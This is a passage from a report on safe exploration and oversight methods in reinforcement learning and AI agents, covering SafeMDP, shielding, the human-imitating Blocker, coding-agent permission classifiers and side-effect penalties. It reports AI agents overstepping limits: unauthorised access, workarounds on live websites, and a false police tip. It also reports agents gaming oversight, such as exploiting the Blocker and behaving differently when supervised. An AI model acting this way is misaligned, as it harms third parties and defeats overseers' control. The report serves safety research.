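Real measurements contain noise, so SafeMDP models the safety value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every state a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. The model treats nearby states as similar, so the margin is small near a measurement and grows with distance. SafeMDP bases its calculation on the estimate minus the margin. If the measurement of 0.6 had a margin of 0.1, SafeMDP would certify only cells no more than two steps away.

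SafeMDP repeats five steps:

1. Calculate an interval for the safety value of every state from the measurements so far.
2. Certify the states that must be safe, given the lower bounds at trusted states and the maximum rate of change.
3. Keep only those that the agent can reach from the trusted set and leave again by a certified route.
4. Find the states where a favourable measurement could certify new ones, and choose the most uncertain of them.
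5. Drive there by the shortest certified path and take a measurement.

Exploration stops when the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen level. The third step keeps the agent from getting stuck. If the corridor had a ledge after cell 4 that the agent could descend but not climb, the agent would stay above it unless it had certified another way back.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores every state it could certify as safe to the desired accuracy, using a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes that the starting set is safe, transitions are known and deterministic, and the designer knows how quickly and irregularly the safety value can vary.

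The proven intervals are extremely wide. They extend √β standard deviations on each side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t counts the measurements, δ is the permitted probability of failure, γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about the safety values, and B limits how irregular those values can be. Even if B were 0 and γ only 1, a δ of 5% would make β about 44,600 at the tenth measurement, which corresponds to 211 standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their experiments. They explain that they were aiming for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

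### Mars again, one metre at a time

SafeMDP's test used a 120 by 70 metre area at the same Martian coordinates, divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the threshold allowed only 25 to leave a margin. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
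| No preference for measurements that expand the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No requirement to return | Quickly got stuck |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the safety threshold and the way back are both necessary. But Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to achieve both safety and good exploration, which they attribute to the map's limited resolution. One tuned setting, 14.5 metres, is the distance over which the process treats heights as similar. Researchers with a complete map can correct a bad setting after a failed run, but a rover in unknown terrain would need a good one before its first move.

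### A pendulum that never falls

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, and a learning algorithm may change the policy that is supposed to bring them back to safety. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) handles both problems by defining safety as stability. A state is safe under a policy if the policy eventually brings the system from that state to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright.

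Safe exploration methods can use a Lyapunov function to check, without simulating forever, that a policy will bring a system to its target. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. If the policy reduces the function's value at every step throughout a region where that value is below a fixed limit, every run that starts in the region stays there and reaches the target.

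A Gaussian process learns the errors in a rough physical model and predicts the next value with a margin of uncertainty. Suppose the current value at a grid point is 5 and the prediction for the next step is 4.6 ± 0.4. The next value might be as high as 5, which is no decrease, so the check fails. If more data narrow the prediction to 4.6 ± 0.2, the next value is at most 4.8 and the check can pass. The algorithm also requires an extra margin to cover the states between grid points. New data thus enlarge the region in which the agent can safely collect more data.

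The test used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright once it tilted past a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction, and the initial policy worked only near the upright position. The pendulum never fell during training, and after 50 data points, a neural-network policy performed much better and had a larger safe region.

The policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The grid limits the method more than the network's size does, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and a pendulum has only two. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this growth and suggest using finer grids only where necessary. They also fixed β at 2, which gives a high probability that the check is correct at each individual state, but not that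 it is correct at every state simultaneously.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) predict whole trajectories with confidence intervals and require each plan to end in a set where safe actions are sure to exist. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole.

### Why distance fails for images and text

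All these guarantees depend on a limit to how abruptly safety values or the system's dynamics can change. Turchetta and colleagues say safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety values, for example if they can change discontinuously. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the same point about dynamics, since a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can drastically change its behaviour.

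Metres are a useful measure of distance on terrain because neighbouring patches of ground tend to have similar heights. Text has no equally useful measure. Suppose distance is the number of words that differ between two replies, safety runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. "Do not take these pills with alcohol" might score 0.9, but deleting "not" could lower the score to 0.1, so the maximum change per word must be at least 0.8. A score of 0.9 then guarantees safety only within (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5 words, which covers only the reply itself. The agent would have to test every reply separately, including the dangerous ones.

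Images have the same problem. In Seaquest, a safe state and a fatal one can differ by a few pixels in the oxygen gauge, while moving the submarine through empty water changes many more pixels without adding danger.

A neural network could provide a more meaningful distance, but the guarantee would then depend on that network. Learned representations can fail on unfamiliar objects, as the robot arm's filter did with M&M's bags. The guarantee would also require a proven limit on how quickly danger can change in the learned representation. A sample of safe states can't prove that limit, because danger may change abruptly in states the agent hasn't visited.

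### Gaussian-process shielding in 2026

More recent work avoids certifying a whole region. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, checks only the path ahead of the agent. The method needs a backup controller and an invariant set, a region which that controller provably never leaves. Before each action, the shield works as follows:

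1. Predict the state after the learned policy's action, with a region of uncertainty around it.
2. Predict the next N steps under the backup controller, letting the uncertainty grow.
3. Allow the action if every uncertainty region avoids danger and the last lies inside the invariant set.
4. Otherwise, let the backup controller act.

This guarantee holds for any learned policy, as a classical shield's does, but it is only probabilistic. If the permitted risk is 0.01% per step, the agent is guaranteed to stay safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 90%.

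Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the average return and the second is the probability of a safe run at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 / 100% | 152.0 / 98.0% | 171.0 / 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88.4% |
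| Navigation around an obstacle | 22.9 / 100% | 15.3 / 93.9% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 97.6% | 624 / 0% |

The shield had no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller, which made their problem harder. The shield's drawback is clearest on the cart-pole, where its return was less than a fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

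Early in training, however, some violations occurred because the Gaussian process had too little data to produce reliable uncertainty estimates. The theorem assumes a well-calibrated model, so it does not apply to this phase, which is when safe exploration is meant to protect the agent.

Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observed dimensions, was the largest test. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup controller alone earned the return of exactly 1,000, which is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and says finding large enough sets for complex robots is an open problem.

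The time needed for exact Gaussian process calculations also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Goodall uses an approximation that summarises the data with a smaller set of points.

### Simulators, logged data and sandboxes

Developers of deep-learning systems mostly try to make mistakes harmless rather than certify each exploratory action as safe. In a simulator, a robot can crash thousands of times without breaking anything. The Safety Gym agents and the ReGuard guardrail for driving both learned in simulators. But behaviour that is safe in a simulator may be dangerous in a real environment that works differently.

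Learning from logged data removes much of the need for trial and error. Language models first learn to predict text that people have written, so they can produce sensible commands before running any. But a log contains only actions that somebody took and recorded, so it may provide little evidence of what happens when an agent does something no person would have tried.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs and delete files without affecting anything outside it. It works with a model of any size and needs no measure of distance between actions. Its safety depends on the isolation, which people can configure incorrectly.

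Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such failures. During security tests built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company identified one incident from January 2026 only after assembling more transcripts in August.

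### Claude on live websites

Some evaluations need the real internet because they measure how well an agent completes tasks there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes what Claude did with that access. The cases come from testing and everyday internal use, so they concern agents acting in unfamiliar environments more than agents learning by trial and error. The safety problem is the same because nobody had checked beforehand which actions were safe on which sites.

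The report groups the behaviour into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents.

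A false police tip shows how an incomplete rule can fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

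According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18, and the company found it in its logs 72 days later, on September 28. Public disclosure came 11 days after that. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable".

Neither idea behind SafeMDP would have solved this problem. The agent can't be sure of undoing a submitted tip, but a rule against irreversible actions would also stop it from sending legitimate forms. Similarity to known safe cases is also a poor guide, because a police tip form and a newsletter sign-up may have almost the same fields and buttons.

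The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one new measure, a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

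Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports Anthropic's claim that its new tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but developers already knew about those cases when they tested the tools. Rijo also notes that the report omits the number of incidents and the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how often an agent with live access does something unsafe.

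### Safe exploration on the four tests

Certified exploration runs with neural-network policies when the system is small. SafeMDP covered 8,400 cells, and the stability method handled two dimensions. Gaussian-process shielding ran in 11 dimensions, but only by never letting the learned policy act. None of these methods has a suitable measure of distance for raw images or text.

The guarantees hold for neural networks if the assumptions about smoothness and calibration are true. In their experiments, SafeMDP and the stability method used much narrower confidence intervals than their theorems require for a whole run, so their clean safety records are experimental results that the theorems don't guarantee. The 2026 shield's early violations show that calibration can fail when data are scarce.

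SafeMDP beat random exploration and versions of itself with parts removed, but it was not compared with a handwritten rule. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that a Mars rover could measure nearby terrain accurately with stereo cameras. A rover with such cameras could follow a rule of refusing any slope, up or down, that was too steep for it to climb, so it could always retrace its path. Similarly, the main comparison of Gaussian-process shielding did not include the backup controller on its own, which would have matched the shield on Hopper.

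Of these methods, SafeOpt's approach has come closest to deployment, in tuning a quadrotor controller for a specific task. A leading AI company uses sandboxes and access restrictions, without a comparable theorem to support them.

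## Human vetoes imitated by a trained classifier

A person watching an agent can stop a dangerous action without a formal rule or a measure of distance between states. But deep reinforcement learning takes millions of steps, too many for a person to watch. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's decisions from a few hours of examples and then take over.

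### From a person to the Blocker

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Nobody has to write a definition. The procedure has three phases:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
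2. The game pauses while a neural network called the Blocker learns to predict the person's decisions from the screen and the proposed action.
3. The Blocker takes over, the game returns to normal speed, and training continues for 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent can learn the game. Like a formal shield, the Blocker stays on permanently, but it is trained only on examples.

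### Three Atari games

In each game, a person oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

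At the lower rate in Road Runner, a million frames would contain about 100 deaths instead of 5,000.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Preventing lost points would have been a much harder test, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. The experiments therefore leave out cases like a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

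Other agents received the penalty but could still carry out the catastrophic action. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never seemed to approach zero. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. After mastering the game, the agent under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The probability its network gave to the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers turned learning off and had the agent always pick its most likely action, the attempts stopped.

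### How the agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. Deep reinforcement learning agents tend to learn to die at the right moment on level 1, because the game then repeats part of that level, where they score more easily than on level 2. A reliable Blocker would have prevented this.

The first version of the Blocker kept deaths low early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote there. That position looks different from others in the game, which presumably explains why the Blocker missed the danger.

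Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame (the figure in the table). Bad labels seem to explain much of the failure, but the corrected Blocker still didn't prevent every death.

A deeper problem is distribution shift. The Blocker is trained on situations that a novice agent reaches but later has to classify those that a skilled agent reaches. If the novice visits the top right corner once in 100,000 frames, a training set of 20,000 frames has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Testing the Blocker on other frames from the same period probably wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would rarely show the corner either. But once the agent learns that dying there raises its score, it may go there in every game.

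Learning steers the agent toward catastrophes that the Blocker misses. The agent is penalized only when the Blocker stops an action, so a missed catastrophe can earn it reward. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that fool a neural network.

In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even for a different learning algorithm and for an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same however it got there, while in Road Runner the coyote can catch the bird in many different positions.

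Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person return to label more examples as the agent's behaviour changes. This would help only if the person returned before the agent exploited a gap in the classifier.

### The cost of watching

The time a person has to spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per observation, ρ is the ratio of all observations to those that show a catastrophic action, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

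Human supervision took little time because the novice agent often tried the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid the move, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had avoided the move this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour days, to teach one very simple rule. With this method, supervision takes longer when the agent seldom attempts catastrophes.

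Human oversight also takes longer when the agent explores slowly. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, the watching would take about two and a half years without a break.

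This problem nearly arose in the Space Invaders experiment. After the person stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Collecting enough examples of all three would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers instead started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere.

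Other remedies would reduce N or ρ. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, or the system could call the person only in unfamiliar situations. The second idea needs a detector that never overlooks a new kind of danger. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes a model-based blocker designed to learn more from each example. With 500 to 2,000 steps of human oversight, it was on average 20% more accurate than a model-free one.

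### Permission prompts

Products built on language models have their users act as overseers. OpenAI's *Operator system card* describes how Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, prompts users to confirm critical actions before it takes them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was read-only by default and needed explicit approval to edit files or run commands.

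Users approve almost every request coding agents make. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Giri and Raina report 97.1% for the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects.

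These figures are a problem for the 2017 method. A network trained to copy users' clicks could match 97% of them by approving everything. Saunders and Sastry labelled the data themselves and watched every frame for catastrophes, which few users of a coding agent will do.

### Classifiers that approve routine actions

Developers have therefore replaced most permission prompts with a second language model that reviews actions. Like the Blocker, it replaces the person, but it applies written instructions instead of learning the task from a log of vetoes.

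Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that decides whether to block an agent's actions. Read-only actions and edits to files within the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the case before making the final decision. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Its instructions include more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage.

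OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 of them and rejected 7, and only 3 of those required the user's attention. Kiro's reviewer can also pass doubtful cases to the user, and does so for about 2% of the actions it reviews.

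The developers' own tests give these miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions approved |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex, synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped | 9.7% |

With both stages running, Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones, so adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

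The 17% figure is the most realistic of these, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the sample is small because, for each case, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The same rarity, expressed as a high ρ, made careful agents laborious to supervise in Pong. Language models make it possible to build a reviewer without thousands of labelled catastrophes, but measuring its reliability still requires real examples.

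### Limits that nobody stated

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The system let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. This was partly because file edits within the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something, skip the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the limits.

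In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Of 143 actions that exceeded the agent's permissions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

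The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger reviewing models did not consistently help when the requests left out the limits. The high miss rates were therefore due more to the requests than to the reviewers' ability, and a careful person with only the same information might have done little better. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

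Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one test, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations often mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

Distribution shift can also return in these products, because an agent whose action is blocked will usually try something else. Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code resumes asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. These limits allow much less trial and error than the 16 million frames in Road Runner.

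### Imitated vetoes on the four tests

The method works with a policy of any size because it deals only with the actions the policy proposes. In 2017 the main obstacle was human labour. General-purpose language models have since largely removed that obstacle for actions they can read as text. Reviewing an action still takes time and compute, but the median review in Kiro takes less than a second.

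This method never had a safety theorem that could carry over to deep models. The original goal was to learn without a single catastrophe, and the Blocker achieved it in two games with very simple catastrophes. Developers of the current products claim much less. OpenAI's documentation describes its reviewer as "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

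Blocking beat a penalty alone in the Atari games, though Saunders and colleagues did not test handwritten rules. In Pong, a one-line rule that moves the paddle up near the bottom of the screen would have had the same effect. The evidence for Anthropic's classifier is stronger, because an experiment compared it with the obvious alternative, a person clicking through prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Among real sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

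This is the first method in this report with clear evidence of routine use in products. Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and later extended this to all plans. Codex and Kiro offer their own classifiers as an option. These products use the veto to supervise models that have already been trained, whereas Saunders and colleagues designed it to keep an agent safe while it was still learning.

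## Side-effect penalties and other methods from the AI safety grid worlds

Coding agents that exceeded their permissions mostly broke unstated limits. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine test tasks built around problems of this kind, including five in which the reward leaves out something the designers want. The grids have at most 10×10 squares, small enough for tabular methods, but the researchers tested deep agents on them.

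### A visible reward and a hidden score

In a typical task, reaching the goal adds 50 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The agent learns from this visible reward. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers really want.

In the side-effects task, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down traps it permanently in a corner, which lowers the hidden score by 10. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for this route, and 43 on both for a detour that pushes the box sideways.

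In the interruption task, the agent has to cross a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. A button off the direct path disables the tile. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. On the direct route, the agent earns 42 if it gets through and −100 if it is stopped and spends all 100 steps of the run without reaching the goal, for an average of −29. With the button, it always earns 38. The hidden score counts only runs without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38.

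The safe exploration task takes place on an island, where the agent must never touch the water, even while learning. The agent receives its distance from the water as extra information.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does, and Rainbow extends DQN.

| Task | A2C | Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | Ignored whether the box could be moved back | Ignored whether the box could be moved back |
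| Interruption | Learned to press the button | Left the button alone |
| Safe exploration | Reached the goal, after entering the water over 100 times | Reached the goal, after entering the water over 100 times |

An agent using a table of perfectly accurate values would also choose a return of 45 over 43, so the neural networks did not cause the side effects. Leike and colleagues expected this failure because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects. Both algorithms also ignored the distance to the water.

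### Language models on the same grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the grids into text prompts that showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers. In the side-effects task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden score. Since the largest deduction is 10, an average gap of 9.5 means the model pushed the box into a corner in at least nine runs out of ten.

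Another grid has a shortcut across a tile that deducts 30 points from the agent's visible score, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The tile always deducts 30 from the hidden score. An agent that always takes the shortcut therefore averages 15 points more on the visible score than on the hidden one. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score, 14.7 more than on the hidden one. It took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so it probably had not worked out what the tile did.

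After reinforcement learning, however, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. The gap was still 15, but a visible average of 40 means the model was almost never punished. It had apparently learned to avoid the tile when supervised and cross it when unsupervised, which is the behaviour the task is meant to detect.

In the boat race, an agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth instead of completing laps. Trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did this. Their visible reward rose to about 22 while their hidden score stayed near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In ablations on the shortcut task, neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor finer-grained credit for individual steps prevented the unsafe behaviour.

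### Two ways to penalise a broken vase

Suppose a vase stands between a robot and a door. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the door, and each step subtracts 1. It can knock the vase over and reach the door in 4 steps, slide the vase aside and take 5, or walk around it and take 6. Without a penalty for side effects, the robot breaks the vase because that route takes the fewest steps.

A fixed penalty for moving anything is the same whether the robot breaks the vase or slides it aside. Breaking it is quicker, so the robot never slides it. The robot walks around the vase if the penalty is above 2 and breaks it if the penalty is below 2.

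Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises the agent for losing access to states that it could still have reached if it had done nothing. If a vase can stand in three places or lie broken, breaking it puts three of the four arrangements out of reach, while sliding it puts none.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define its reward as

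R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The sum covers n auxiliary goals, and Q_i is the best return the agent could earn on goal i after its next action. The penalty is the average change in these returns when the agent acts instead of doing nothing for one step.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for putting the vase on a table. If the robot waits, it can earn this in five further steps, which is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9. Sliding the vase adds two steps to that goal, and walking away adds one. With λ = 5, and counting the penalty only for the first move, the totals are:

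| Choice | Ordinary reward | Value of auxiliary goal | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the vase | 6 | 0 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Slide it aside | 5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 4.44 |
| Walk around it | 4 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 3.70 |

The robot now slides the vase aside. The designer doesn't have to choose a goal about vases, and in the original small grids the auxiliary goals were random. But at least one auxiliary goal has to depend on the vase. If the only one were to stand by the window, the robot would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

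Turner and colleagues also prove that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the two states' values for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With k = 2 and the γ of 0.97 used in their experiments, this bound is 1.97, while the largest possible value is 33.3.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues had already pointed out a drawback of comparing with inaction. If doing nothing would have led to a bad outcome, an agent may bring about that outcome after completing its task. For example, a robot rewarded for watering a dying plant might later let it die.

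### From dozens of states to billions

Both methods need far more computation in larger environments. A simple version of relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, which means 6,561 estimates for a 9×9 grid and 10¹⁸ for a billion states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) concluded that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

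SafeLife is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them.

Turner and colleagues brought AUP to SafeLife by learning a single auxiliary goal:

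1. Explore at random for 100,000 steps and record what the agent observes.
2. Train a network to compress each observation into a single number, and use that number as the auxiliary reward.
3. Spend a million steps learning the Q-values for this reward.
4. Train the agent with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared AUP with ordinary PPO and with a fixed penalty for every cell that differs from its initial state.

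| Task | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Fixed penalty, compared with AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns (easy) | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

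AUP's advantage was clearest where the world changed by itself, because the fixed penalty also punished the agent for changes it hadn't caused. In the static tasks, the fixed penalty was a strong competitor because it closely matched the side-effect score.

A second version replaced the learned compression with a random formula. In the changing world, it matched AUP's reward and caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO, but it made little difference elsewhere.

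The researchers tested the agents in the environments used for training, usually eight per set. In a separate comparison, side effects tended to rise with the number of environments, although every version of AUP still caused fewer than PPO. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, whereas extra goals had helped in the small grids. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

AUP would also miss some of the most important side effects of a language-model agent that runs commands. For example, an agent that emails a customer's private data to a stranger can still do nearly everything it could do before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with distant effects that don't change the agent's own auxiliary values.

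### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied when a learning agent is safely interruptible, meaning it learns neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. They considered interruptions that override the agent's action. Their result explains why Rainbow did not press the button.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor where going forward is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. In half of its runs, a person forces it to turn back. A detour worth 7 avoids the corridor. With γ = 0.9, the two main tabular learning rules value entering the corridor differently:

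- Q-learning uses the best next action, whatever the robot actually does. Its target is always 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot keeps using the corridor.
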